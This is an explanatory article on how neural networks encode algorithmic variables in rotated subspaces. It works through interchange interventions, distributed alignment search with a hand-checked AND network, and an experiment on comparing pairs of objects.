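# How neural networks encode the variables of an algorithm in rotated subspaces rather than single neurons

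## What a rotated subspace is and how interventions test for one

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. For a given input, each neuron takes a numerical value, its activation. Training adjusts the weights between neurons until the outputs are right, but nobody decides what a particular neuron should represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which algorithm, if any, a trained network follows.

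A candidate algorithm for a small reasoning task is often easy to write down. Suppose the task is to say whether two pairs of objects, (w, x) and (y, z), stand in the same relation, so that the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A program could check whether w equals x, check whether y equals z, and compare the two results. These two truth values are high-level variables, meaning quantities that the proposed algorithm computes on the way to its answer. A network that follows the same algorithm has to hold them somewhere in its activations. It might store each one in its own neuron or group of neurons, or along its own direction in the space of activations, with many neurons contributing to it. In the second case, searching one neuron at a time can miss both variables.

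### A layer as a vector

For each input, a layer of n neurons produces n numbers, which form a vector, or a point in n-dimensional space. The neuron basis, or standard basis, is the coordinate system that gives each neuron its own axis. Other coordinate systems describe the same points equally well. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat region through the origin. A rotated subspace is one whose directions need not line up with any neuron's axis.

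An example with two neurons shows the difference. Let a be 1 if w equals x and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if y equals z and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network encodes a along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and b along (−0.8, 0.6), so that the activation vector is a × (0.6, 0.8) + b × (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and they are the two neuron axes rotated by about 53 degrees.

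| a | b | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 | −0.8 × neuron 1 + 0.6 × neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 is positive only when a is true and b is false, so it represents neither a nor b alone. The weighted sums in the last two columns recover a and b exactly. They are the coordinates of the same four points after a rotation.

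### Why decoding is not enough

Researchers often look for a variable by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict its value from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. If we added a third neuron to the layer above, made it copy a, and set all its outgoing weights to zero, a probe could read a from it perfectly even though the neuron would have no effect on any answer. A probe may also compute the variable itself. If a layer only stores w and x, a flexible enough probe can compare them and predict "w equals x" with high accuracy, even though the layer has not compared them.

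Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, therefore ask for causal explanations, which identify the internal quantities that make a difference to the output. They point out that neural networks are unusually well suited to such explanations. An experimenter can measure and overwrite every activation in a network exactly, whereas nobody can reset one variable in an economy or the weather and leave the rest alone.

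### Interchange interventions

The standard experiment of this kind is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. It uses two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records part of its internal state at a chosen layer, then runs the network on the base, replacing the corresponding values with the recorded ones. The experimenter also runs the algorithm on the base, with the variable under test set to its value for the source. If the swapped part of the network encodes that variable, the network and the algorithm should produce the same output.

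Suppose the base has a = 0 and b = 1, the source has a = 1 and b = 0, and we are testing a. The algorithm takes a = 1 from the source and keeps b = 1 from the base. The two values are equal, so it outputs "yes". Suppose also that the later layers of the network compute the two weighted sums from the table, round each to 0 or 1 and compare them.

- Copying neuron 1 gives the vector (0.6, 0.6). The sums are 0.84 and −0.12, which round to a = 1 and b = 0, and the network answers "no". The swap has changed both variables.
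- Copying neuron 2 gives (−0.8, 0.8), with sums of 0.16 and 1.12. The answer is again "no", because a has not changed.
- Copying only the component along (0.6, 0.8) gives (−0.2, 1.4). This is exactly the vector for a = 1 and b = 1, and the network answers "yes".

For a subspace of any size, the new activation vector is base + P(source − base), where P is the projection onto the subspace. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same operation in three steps: rotate both vectors, exchange the chosen coordinates, and rotate back. The paper calls an alignment localist if it pairs each high-level variable with its own separate set of neurons, and distributed if it pairs each variable with its own subspace, in which case one neuron may contribute to several variables. The right direction in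 the example is known in advance, but in a trained network someone has to find it. The paper introduces distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation by gradient descent while the network stays frozen.

One swap is weak evidence, so experimenters repeat it over many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the fraction of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The four settings of a and b give sixteen ordered pairs of base and source. Over these pairs, copying neuron 1 gives an IIA of 25%, copying neuron 2 gives 75%, and copying the rotated direction gives 100%. An intervention can get a partial score even when the layer perfectly encodes a. Neuron 2's axis lies fairly close to the direction that carries a, so copying that neuron often works.

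An IIA is meaningful only relative to a baseline. With two equally common answers, guessing gives 50%, which Geiger and colleagues use as the chance level for the task with two pairs of objects. A swap that does nothing also scores 50% on the sixteen pairs, because the base and the source agree on a in half of them. For those pairs the algorithm predicts no change, so an unchanged network is right. If one answer is more common, a network that always gives it scores that answer's share, so the baseline rises above 50%.

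### Distributed representation

The idea that concepts and units need not match one to one is much older than these experiments. It took its modern form in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), a two-volume work that introduced neural network models as a way to understand cognition (Rogers and McClelland, 2014). One of its chapters, *Distributed Representations* by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), starts from the most straightforward scheme, a local representation, which uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. The chapter presents efficient use of the network's processing abilities as the scheme's strength, and automatic generalisation as one of its virtues. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights that act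 on the chimpanzee pattern, the change carries over to the similar pattern for gorillas.

Hinton and colleagues described networks that hold different variables in separate modules of units. In their example, one module represents who does the liking and another represents what is liked, so the network can represent chimpanzees and onions at once. Within each module, the patterns share units. Hinton and colleagues called such representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A rotated subspace can also keep one variable separate from another, without having any units of its own.

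That last step owes most to Paul Smolensky, who wrote the chapter "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models" in the same work. Geiger and colleagues credit him with proposing that a basis not aligned with individual neurons can reveal the interpretable structure of a representation. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) argued more broadly that a network typically uses many "subsymbols", the activities of individual units, to represent what a traditional cognitive model represents with one symbol. On this view, there is little reason to expect a single unit to represent a concept such as "equal".

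Researchers now usually state the idea as the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature, roughly a property of the input, corresponds to a direction, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The hypothesis concerns only how features map to activations, so a feature can itself be a non-linear function of the input. For example, "w equals x" is a non-linear function of w and x, but a layer can still store its truth value along a straight line, as the two-neuron layer does, and the next layer can read it with a single weighted sum. Non-linear encodings are also possible, though Elhage, Hume and colleagues expect them to be inefficient for networks in general.

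### When the neuron basis is special

Whether we should expect variables to lie on the neuron axes depends on what the network does to the activation vector. Suppose one linear map writes the vector h and another, with weight matrix W, reads it. If we multiply the writing weights by any rotation R and replace W with WR⁻¹, the layer holds Rh instead of h, but the next layer still receives WR⁻¹Rh = Wh. The new network computes the same function on every input, even though the individual coordinates have different values. The function therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of axes, and Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has no privileged basis.

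An activation function that acts on each neuron separately breaks this symmetry. The most common simple example is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Applied to (−0.8, 0.6), it gives (0, 0.6). If the same vector is first rotated into the coordinates a and b of the table, it becomes (0, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (−0.8, 0.6). Because the result depends on whether the rotation comes before or after ReLU, adjusting the neighbouring weights cannot compensate for a general rotation. The neuron axes are now a privileged basis, so there is a reason for features to align with them during training, but no guarantee that they will. An experimenter can still describe the activations in rotated coordinates and intervene there.

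Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, carry a vector called the residual stream at each position in the text. Attention layers and small feed-forward networks called MLPs use linear maps to read from this vector and add their results to it. Inside an MLP, an activation function acts on each hidden neuron separately. MLP neurons therefore have a privileged basis, and the residual stream should have none, apart from a small effect of the normalisation step that usually precedes each layer.

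Trained transformers fit this account only in part, because training favours the standard axes even though the network doesn't need them to function. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of these coordinates reached extreme values, which would have been spread over all the coordinates if the axes had been chosen at random. The paper also describes a model with a normalisation step that treats all rotations alike. Randomly rotating all of this model's weights after training barely changed the loss, while changing the random seed at the start of training made a much larger difference. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers also learned as well as the original.

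They provisionally suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each weight's update separately and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are written. Later work supports this explanation. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a variant of Adam that rescales updates in a rotated basis, which nearly eliminated the extreme activations. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studied attention heads, which compare a query vector with a key vector and give the same result if both rotate together. He started pairs of transformers that computed the same function and differed only by such rotations. Plain gradient descent kept them equivalent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their combined query–key matrices had a relative difference of 56%. The optimiser can therefore make the axes of a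 residual stream statistically unusual, so an extreme value on one axis is not evidence that the axis encodes a high-level variable.

### Spread, sharing and superposition

A variable can be spread over several neurons without any neuron helping to encode several variables, and a neuron can help encode several variables without the layer holding more features than it has neurons. Discussions of distributed representation often conflate these three properties.

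Suppose a layer of four neurons encodes a in neurons 1 and 2 and b in neurons 3 and 4, so that no neuron encodes both. An experimenter can change a without changing b by copying the values of neurons 1 and 2 together, so a localist alignment is sufficient.

In the table's two-neuron layer, each neuron responds to both a and b. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) names them as a key obstacle to using single neurons as the units of analysis. Neither neuron here isolates a or b, but a rotation separates the two variables perfectly because they lie at right angles in a two-dimensional space.

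Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions, such as 20 features into 5, and then reconstruct the list. A linear network kept the most important features, one for each dimension, and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at the output represented additional features when most features were absent from any given input, using directions that were no longer at right angles. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like weak activity in others, but rare features are seldom active together and the ReLU can filter out some of the noise.

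Rotation does not remove interference between features, because it preserves the angles between them. For example, three features in a plane can point 120 degrees apart. If only the second is active, at strength 1, the vector still has a component of −0.5 along the first feature's direction. An interchange intervention along that direction would copy −0.5, although the corresponding value in the algorithm is 0. Later layers may not correct this error, so IIA can be below 100% even if every feature has its own direction.

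## A two-neuron AND network rotated by 20 degrees

Geiger and colleagues explain distributed alignment search with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, which are 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and it computes logical AND, so the answer should be "true" only when both inputs are. Nobody trained this network. Geiger and colleagues chose the weights so that the two hidden neurons, H1 and H2, hold the input vector turned by 20 degrees:

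- H1 = x1 cos 20° − x2 sin 20° ≈ 0.940 x1 − 0.342 x2
- H2 = x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20° ≈ 0.342 x1 + 0.940 x2
- O = H1 + H2 − 1.8

The network answers "true" if the output O is positive.

| x1 | x2 | H1 | H2 | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

All four answers are right, although the only "true" clears the threshold by just 0.08.

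The proposed algorithm has one high-level variable for each argument and outputs "true" if both are true. The table seems to support a localist alignment, in which H1 represents the first argument and H2 represents the second. H1 is about 0.6 or more whenever x1 is 1, and 0 or less whenever x1 is 0, so a probe could read the first argument from H1 alone without error. H2 separates the two values of x2 just as cleanly.

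### Copying one neuron

An interchange intervention gives a different result. With [0,1] as the base and [1,1] as the source, copying H1 from the source changes the base's hidden vector to (0.60, 0.94). O is then −0.26, so the network outputs "false". The algorithm outputs "true" under the matching intervention, because it takes "true" for the first argument from the source and keeps "true" for the second from the base.

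The swap fails because the first input contributes to both neurons, adding 0.94 to H1 and 0.34 to H2. Copying only H1 omits the second contribution, so the output is 0.34 too low, at 0.08 − 0.34 = −0.26. Under Geiger and colleagues' strict definition, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network only if the two agree under every intervention, so this one failure refutes the alignment.

The failure is much harder to see in an average over many swaps. The four inputs give sixteen ordered pairs of base and source. The next table shows how often the network matches the algorithm when we test the first argument by copying different parts of the hidden layer. The last column covers only the four pairs for which the algorithm predicts a change from the base's answer.

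| Part copied | Matches in all 16 pairs | Matches in the 4 pairs with a predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 0 |
| H1 | 15 | 3 |
| H2 | 11 | 2 |
| H1 and H2 | 12 | 3 |
| Component along (0.94, 0.34) | 16 | 4 |

Copying H1 gives an IIA of 94%, which is less impressive than it would look in a large network because the baseline here is 75%. The baseline is this high because the algorithm predicts "false" for twelve of the sixteen pairs. In eight of those, the base's second argument is false, so the answer is "false" whatever the first argument is.

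One of H1's successes is also a coincidence. With base [0,1] and source [1,0], the swap produces the hidden vector (0.94, 0.94), which the network never produces on its own. H2 is 0.34 too low because it lacks the contribution of a true first argument, and the copied H1 is 0.34 too high because it lacks the reduction from the base's true second argument. These errors cancel in the sum, so the output is correct.

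### Undoing the rotation

Turning the hidden vector back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates:

- Y1 = 0.940 H1 + 0.342 H2
- Y2 = −0.342 H1 + 0.940 H2

Since this rotation is the inverse of the one in the weights, Y1 equals x1 and Y2 equals x2. The base [0,1] therefore has rotated coordinates (0, 1) and the source [1,1] has (1, 1). Copying Y1 into the base gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives the hidden vector (0.60, 1.28). The output is now 0.08 and the network answers "true", as the algorithm predicts.

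Copying Y1 always produces the hidden vector for the source's first input and the base's second input. The network gives the correct output for all four such vectors, so the other fifteen pairs need no separate check.

Copying the component along any line between about 14 and 23 degrees from the H1 axis also matches the algorithm on all sixteen pairs. The output is only "true" or "false", so a slightly wrong direction still gives the right answers as long as none of them crosses the threshold. A perfect IIA on a small set of discrete answers therefore leaves some doubt about exactly where the variable lies.

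### How DAS searches for the rotation

Before DAS, experimenters looked for an alignment by testing sets of neurons one by one, which soon becomes impractical. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, and testing them all would take nearly two decades at about one per second, roughly the speed Geiger and colleagues report for their own neuron search. Their implementation of DAS took 502 seconds on the same problem. Rotated subspaces form a continuous family, so nobody could list them all, but gradient descent can move through them in small steps.

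DAS needs a general formula for the swap. Let h(b) be the layer's activation vector for the base b, and let s₁ to sₘ be source inputs, one for each of the m variables to be changed. The matrix R rotates the vector into new coordinates, which the experimenter divides into separate blocks Y₀ to Yₘ. Πⱼ keeps the coordinates in block Yⱼ and sets the others to zero. The new activation vector is

h* = R⁻¹ ( Π₀ R h(b) + Π₁ R h(s₁) + … + Πₘ R h(sₘ) ).

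Block Y₀ comes from the base and holds everything the swap should leave unchanged. Each other block comes from its own source. If R is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to ordinary copying of neurons. In the test of the first argument above, R is the rotation by −20 degrees, Y₁ contains only the coordinate Y1, and Y₀ contains Y2.

Training then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a base and one or more sources.
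2. Run the algorithm with the chosen variables set to their source values, and record its answer as the target.
3. Run the network on the base with h* in place of h(b).
4. Compare the network's output with the target, and adjust R to reduce the difference.

Written as an objective, DAS looks for the R that minimises the sum, over bases and sources, of

Loss( network's output with h*, algorithm's output with the source values ).

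Geiger and colleagues use a cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network assigns a high probability to the target answer. The gradient passes backwards through the later layers of the frozen network to R, and only R changes. DAS looks for a subspace where replacing the values changes the network's answer in the predicted way, whereas a probe learns to predict the variable itself.

With two neurons, learning R means learning a single angle, apart from a possible reflection. Suppose the search starts at zero degrees with the input pair [0,1] and [1,1]. The target is "true" but the output is −0.26, so the gradient update shifts the angle to raise the output for this pair. Other pairs give different gradients, and the learned angle is a compromise among them.

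The compromise may not have the highest IIA, because cross-entropy is only a stand-in for IIA, which has no useful gradient because it changes only when an answer flips. In the AND network, if we read O as the log-odds of "true", the average loss is 0.384 for both the H1 axis and the correct direction at 20 degrees. The direction halfway between them has a lower loss, 0.377, but fails one of the sixteen swaps. This happens because the network's outputs are small. If we multiply O by ten, every answer stays the same, but the losses become 0.217 for the H1 axis, 0.107 for the halfway direction and 0.095 for the correct one.

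The search can also end in a local optimum. Geiger and colleagues ran it from three random starting points and reported the best result. They kept R orthogonal throughout, so it could rotate or reflect the activation vector but not stretch it. Its inverse is then its transpose.

### What the experimenter chooses

DAS learns the rotation, but the experimenter supplies the rest of the hypothesis: the algorithm, the layer to search and the number of dimensions for each variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) calls this number the intervention size and notes that it has to be fixed before the search begins.

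In the AND network, a one-dimensional subspace can carry the first argument perfectly. Swapping zero dimensions changes nothing, and swapping both dimensions copies the whole hidden layer, including the second argument. Either way, the network matches the algorithm on only 12 of 16 pairs, whatever the rotation. A low IIA may therefore mean that the experimenter chose the wrong subspace size, not that the variable is absent.

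The usual remedy is to try several subspace sizes. Laird's *Distributed Alignment Search* (2024) describes this as an exhaustive search that must be repeated for every variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant that also learns the size, using soft masks that let each source contribute partially and that sharpen during training. *HyperDAS* (2025) trains a second network to choose the token positions and the subspace for a given concept. Many researchers still set the size by hand, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the manual search as a requirement of standard DAS.

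The computation required also limits the choice of site. A full rotation of 512 activations has 512 × 512 entries, or about 0.26 million. Geiger and colleagues estimate that rotating all the token vectors in one layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, would take 15.4 billion entries. They point out that learning only the directions of the subspace is enough, which takes 1,024 numbers for two dimensions out of 512. *RAVEL* (2024) and *MIB* (2025), two benchmarks for interpretability methods, use this shortcut.

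### Why the axes inside a subspace are arbitrary

The shortcut works because a swap depends only on the subspace, not on the rest of the rotation. Let V be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Then P = VVᵀ is the projection onto the subspace, and a swap with a single source is h* = h(b) + P(h(s) − h(b)). *What is DAS doing?*, a set of notes on the method, says that DAS can be described as learning a low-rank projection instead of a rotation.

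Now rotate or reflect the axes inside the subspace by replacing V with VQ, where Q is any orthogonal k × k matrix. The projection becomes

(VQ)(VQ)ᵀ = V Q Qᵀ Vᵀ = V Vᵀ = P.

The swap is the same with VQ as with V, so every intervention gives the same output, and the loss and IIA don't change. Which axes DAS returns therefore depends on the optimiser's starting point and path. In a one-dimensional subspace, such as the one for the first argument, only the sign of the vector can vary, while larger subspaces allow infinitely many choices of axes.

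The notes use a layer of four neurons in which neurons 2 and 3 carry the variable. A search could return the axes of those two neurons or, equally well, the vectors (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71, −0.71, 0). With either pair, the swap copies neurons 2 and 3 in full and changes nothing else, as a localist alignment would. The second pair only looks like a distributed code because each vector mixes two neurons.

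In the original paper, Geiger and colleagues measured the angles by which their learned matrices rotate the activations. They found that most basis vectors had moved and took this as a sign that the variables were highly distributed. But the angles alone don't show this, because a matrix can rotate many axes and still describe a group of whole neurons. Their comparisons of IIA between rotated subspaces and sets of neurons are better evidence.

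Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove a related result for a much wider class of changes in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* They consider representations divided into blocks of coordinates, with one high-level concept computed from each block. Any invertible change of coordinates within the blocks, linear or not, preserves the causal meaning of replacing a whole block, if the experimenter updates the link between block and concept to match. The only other change guaranteed to preserve this meaning is reordering the coordinates.

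Zaghw and colleagues give an example of a harmful change of coordinates with two binary variables, x1 and x2. They replace x1 with y1, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1, and keep x2 as y2. Recovering x1 now takes both new variables, and setting x1 to 0 means copying the current value of y2 into y1 instead of setting one variable to a constant. The 20-degree rotation in the AND network mixes the inputs in a similar way, so replacing H1 alone does not replace the first argument. But in another of their examples, two blocks mix and the high-level variables survive because the added terms cancel.

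### Measuring each neuron's share

Since the axes are arbitrary, a measure of how far a subspace is spread over neurons should depend on P and not on V. The diagonal of P provides one. Its i-th entry is the sum of the squares in row i of V, and it equals the squared length of neuron i's unit axis after projection onto the subspace. In the AND network, V is the single column (0.940, 0.342), so

P = [ 0.883  0.321 ; 0.321  0.117 ].

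H1 has a share of 0.883 in the subspace for the first argument and H2 has a share of 0.117. For the second argument, the shares are reversed.

Statisticians call these diagonal entries leverage scores, and *Fast approximation of matrix coherence and statistical leverage* (2011) gives the same argument that they don't depend on the chosen basis. Each entry lies between 0 and 1, and the entries sum to k, the dimension of the subspace. An entry is 1 when the neuron's axis lies inside the subspace and 0 when the axis is perpendicular to it. If every entry is 0 or 1, exactly k neurons have an entry of 1 and their axes span the subspace, so the alignment is localist even if the columns of V look mixed. In the four-neuron example, both choices of axes give the diagonal (0, 1, 1, 0).

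Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* gives an example, a hand-built network for the task with two pairs of objects. Its first layer has eight ReLU neurons. The first four compute the positive and negative parts of the difference between w and x, and the last four do the same for y and z. The network matched the algorithm on all 2,048 test examples when the first four neurons were copied to change "w equals x", the last four to change "y equals z", or all eight to change both. The projection matrix onto the subspace for "w equals x" has the diagonal (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so no rotation is necessary.

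At the other extreme, a subspace can be spread evenly over n neurons, giving each a share of k/n. *Randomized algorithms for matrices and data* (2011) gives the example of columns from a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same absolute value. More generally, *The Effect of Coherence on Sampling from Matrices with Orthonormal Columns* (2012) proves that any n numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to k are the neurons' shares for some k-dimensional subspace.

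In every case, k/n is also the average share, so it is the natural point of comparison. In a layer of 16 neurons, an 8-dimensional subspace has an average share of 0.5 whatever its orientation. A neuron with a share of 0.5 is therefore unremarkable in that subspace, but the same share would be well above average in a one-dimensional subspace.

The diagonal describes the geometry of the subspace, not the activity of the neurons, so a neuron that takes the same value on every input can still have a positive share. The diagonal is also only as accurate as the subspace that the search returns. In the AND network, every direction from 14 to 23 degrees gives a perfect IIA, but the share of H1 falls from 0.94 to 0.85 across that range.

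The measure also assumes that R is orthogonal. If R can stretch the activations as well as rotate them, the swap may use an oblique projection, which depends on both the directions copied and the directions held fixed. The diagonal entries of such a projection can be negative or greater than 1, so they can't be interpreted as shares.

### The limits of a linear example

The hidden layer of the AND network is linear, so it has no privileged basis and the choice of axes is arbitrary. We could remove the 20-degree rotation by setting H1 = x1 and H2 = x2 and computing the output as 1.28 H1 + 0.60 H2 − 1.8. Up to rounding, this network gives the same output as the rotated one on every input, but copying H1 now matches the algorithm on all sixteen pairs. Whether the first argument is stored in one neuron or two depends only on how Geiger and colleagues wrote the weights. If they had applied ReLU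 to the hidden neurons, the two versions would no longer be interchangeable in general.

The example proves that a search restricted to neurons can miss a perfect alignment, but it doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks. It is also an unusually easy test because both high-level variables are inputs. The hidden layer doesn't have to compute any intermediate values and only has to pass on the two inputs in a form that a rotation can separate.

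## Equality of pairs in a small feed-forward network

After the AND network, Geiger and colleagues tested a trained network that has to compute its intermediate values. It compares two pairs of objects by evaluating (w = x) = (y = z). As before, a stands for "w equals x" and b for "y equals z", and the answer is "true" when a and b have the same truth value. The answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" for (A, B, C, C).

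Psychologists have used this task since at least the 1980s to test relational reasoning. Only the relations within the pairs matter, so the appearance of any particular object doesn't help. Cognitive scientists widely assume that the natural solution is to compute a and b first and then compare them. The experiment tests whether a small network does the same, and whether it encodes a and b in separate groups of neurons or in rotated subspaces.

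### The network and its training

In the smaller version of the network, each object is a random vector of four numbers, so the whole input has 16. The input passes through three hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons each, and a linear map turns the third layer's activations into a score for each answer. The larger version has 32 neurons in each hidden layer. The paper's formula makes the layers as wide as the input, which implies that each object in the larger version has eight numbers.

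Geiger and colleagues trained the network on 1.92 million examples until it made no mistakes. It also made none on held-out examples built from vectors it had never seen, so it cannot have memorised which objects match. They froze the weights and ran DAS on one layer at a time. For each candidate algorithm, they generated 640,000 swaps to learn the rotation and another 19,200 to test it. "True" and "false" were equally common among the target answers, so chance accuracy is 50%.

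### Three algorithms for one task

A high IIA for one algorithm is easier to interpret if other algorithms for the same task score lower. Geiger and colleagues compared three:

- **Both relations:** compute a and b separately, then compare them.
- **Left relation only:** compute a, then get the answer from a, y and z in a single step.
- **First object:** store w, and leave all the work to the last step.

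All three give the right answer on every input, so we need swaps, rather than the network's accuracy, to tell them apart. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, C) and the source is (D, D, E, E). If we take a from the source, a stays true and b stays false, so the answer is "false". If we take w from the source, the base becomes (D, A, B, C), where neither pair matches, so the answer is "true".

The next table gives the IIA for the first two algorithms, with the best of the three DAS runs in each setting.

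| Neurons per layer | Dimensions per variable | Both relations, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Left relation only, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
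| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Best window of neurons | | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neuron-aligned rotation | | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

For the first-object algorithm, DAS scored between 0.49 and 0.55 in every layer and setting. So in layer 1, DAS can find a and b but not w. Its best alignment for both relations scores 1.00 to two decimals, and both methods restricted to whole neurons score much lower.

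### Eight dimensions have room for the objects themselves

The perfect score comes from the setting with 16 neurons and eight dimensions for each variable, where the two subspaces fill the whole layer. This makes the test easier to pass than it looks. We could run the same kind of swap on the input, where eight of the 16 numbers encode w and x. Copying those eight numbers from the source gives the network an ordinary input, with the source's first pair and the base's second pair. Since the network solves the task, it gives the answer the algorithm predicts, so the IIA at the input is 100% even though the network has not yet compared w with x.

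An eight-dimensional subspace in layer 1 could succeed the same way, by carrying w and x forward without comparing them. Two directions can hardly carry eight independent numbers in a form that the next two layers could unpack, yet they reach 0.97, and a single direction reaches 0.88. These lower scores are better evidence that layer 1 has already compared the objects than the score of 1.00 is.

The table also shows that DAS does not always find the best subspace. An alignment for both relations includes a subspace for a, and some of the swaps in that test replace a alone. If these swaps work almost perfectly, the same subspace should score almost perfectly when only the left relation is aligned. But the search for that alignment, with the same number of dimensions, reached an IIA of only 0.90. If both columns describe the same trained network, all three runs missed a better subspace. So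 although a high IIA shows that a suitable subspace exists, a low IIA shows only that the search did not find one.

### Where the two relations merge

The scores fall quickly after layer 1. In the 16-neuron network, the best IIA for both relations is 0.57 in layer 2 and 0.50 in layer 3. We would expect this fall if the network combines a and b into the answer and keeps only the answer.

Suppose a layer stores only whether a and b agree. Swapping a requires the source's value of a and the base's value of b. The source's stored answer does not determine a, because "true" can mean that both relations hold or that neither does, and the base's stored answer does not determine b for the same reason. If each relation holds half the time, independently of the other, the correct answer after the swap is "true" half the time whatever the two stored answers are, so no intervention on such a layer can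 be correct more than 50% of the time.

On this reading, layer 1 compares the objects within each pair, and layer 2 checks whether the two results match. The 32-neuron network fits this reading less well. Its layer 2 still reaches 0.67, so some trace of the separate relations seems to remain there.

The low score in layer 3 is weaker evidence, because the architecture guarantees it. The final map is linear, so after a swap of a, the score for "true" minus the score for "false" is a sum g + r. The term g depends only on the part copied from the source, and r only on the part kept from the base. Take one source with a true (g₁) and one with a false (g₀), and one base with b true (r₁) and one with b false (r₀). The algorithm requires

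- g₁ + r₁ > 0 and g₀ + r₀ > 0, because a and b agree
- g₁ + r₀ < 0 and g₀ + r₁ < 0, because they differ.

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that g₁ + g₀ + r₁ + r₀ is positive, but adding the two in the second line shows that it is negative, so at most three of the four swaps can succeed. With balanced data, the IIA for a in layer 3 therefore cannot exceed 75%, however the network solves the task. The same argument applies to swaps of b, and to swaps of both variables from two sources.

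Layer 2 has no such ceiling, because another layer of ReLU neurons follows it. Its score of 0.57 therefore reflects this particular network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* repeated the experiment in 2025 with its own 16-neuron networks and also found that rotations stop working deeper in the network, but it reports the substantial drop at layer 3. The layer in which a and b merge may therefore vary between networks trained on the same task.

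A low IIA can also mean that a and b are still separate but no longer lie in linear subspaces. When the 2025 study replaced rotations with non-linear maps, IIA was near-perfect in all three layers, but such maps also score above 80% on untrained networks.

### Relation or objects?

An eight-dimensional subspace has room for both w and x, so Geiger and colleagues tested whether it holds them. They froze the network and the rotation learned for the left relation, then trained a second rotation inside the subspace to isolate w in half of its dimensions. For an eight-dimensional subspace, that half has four dimensions, the size of one object. Each swap copied this half from the source, and the target was the algorithm's answer after replacing only w.

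The IIA was 0.50 or 0.51 in every setting. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the network encodes an abstract equality relation instead of merely storing the objects. The same test did find stored inputs in the paper's other experiment, on the language model BERT, where it split a subspace for a relation between two words almost perfectly into the identities of the words.

This second search adds less than it seems to, because any subspace inside the relation's subspace is also a subspace of layer 1. The first-object algorithm had already failed on all of layer 1, with IIAs between 0.49 and 0.52, so the second search could have succeeded only by finding a subspace that isolates w and that the first search had missed.

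The test also does not rule out a code that stores more than a truth value but less than the two objects. In the hand-built network in Geiger's tutorial, for example, four of the eight first-layer neurons hold the positive and negative parts of w − x. Together they record exactly how the objects differ, not just whether they do. Copying these neurons changes a perfectly, but copying neurons in this layer cannot replace w alone. That would require the difference between the source's w and the base's x, and the layer contains only the differences within each input. A network with this code would pass the test for the relation and fail the test for w, even though it had not reduced the pair to "same" or "different".

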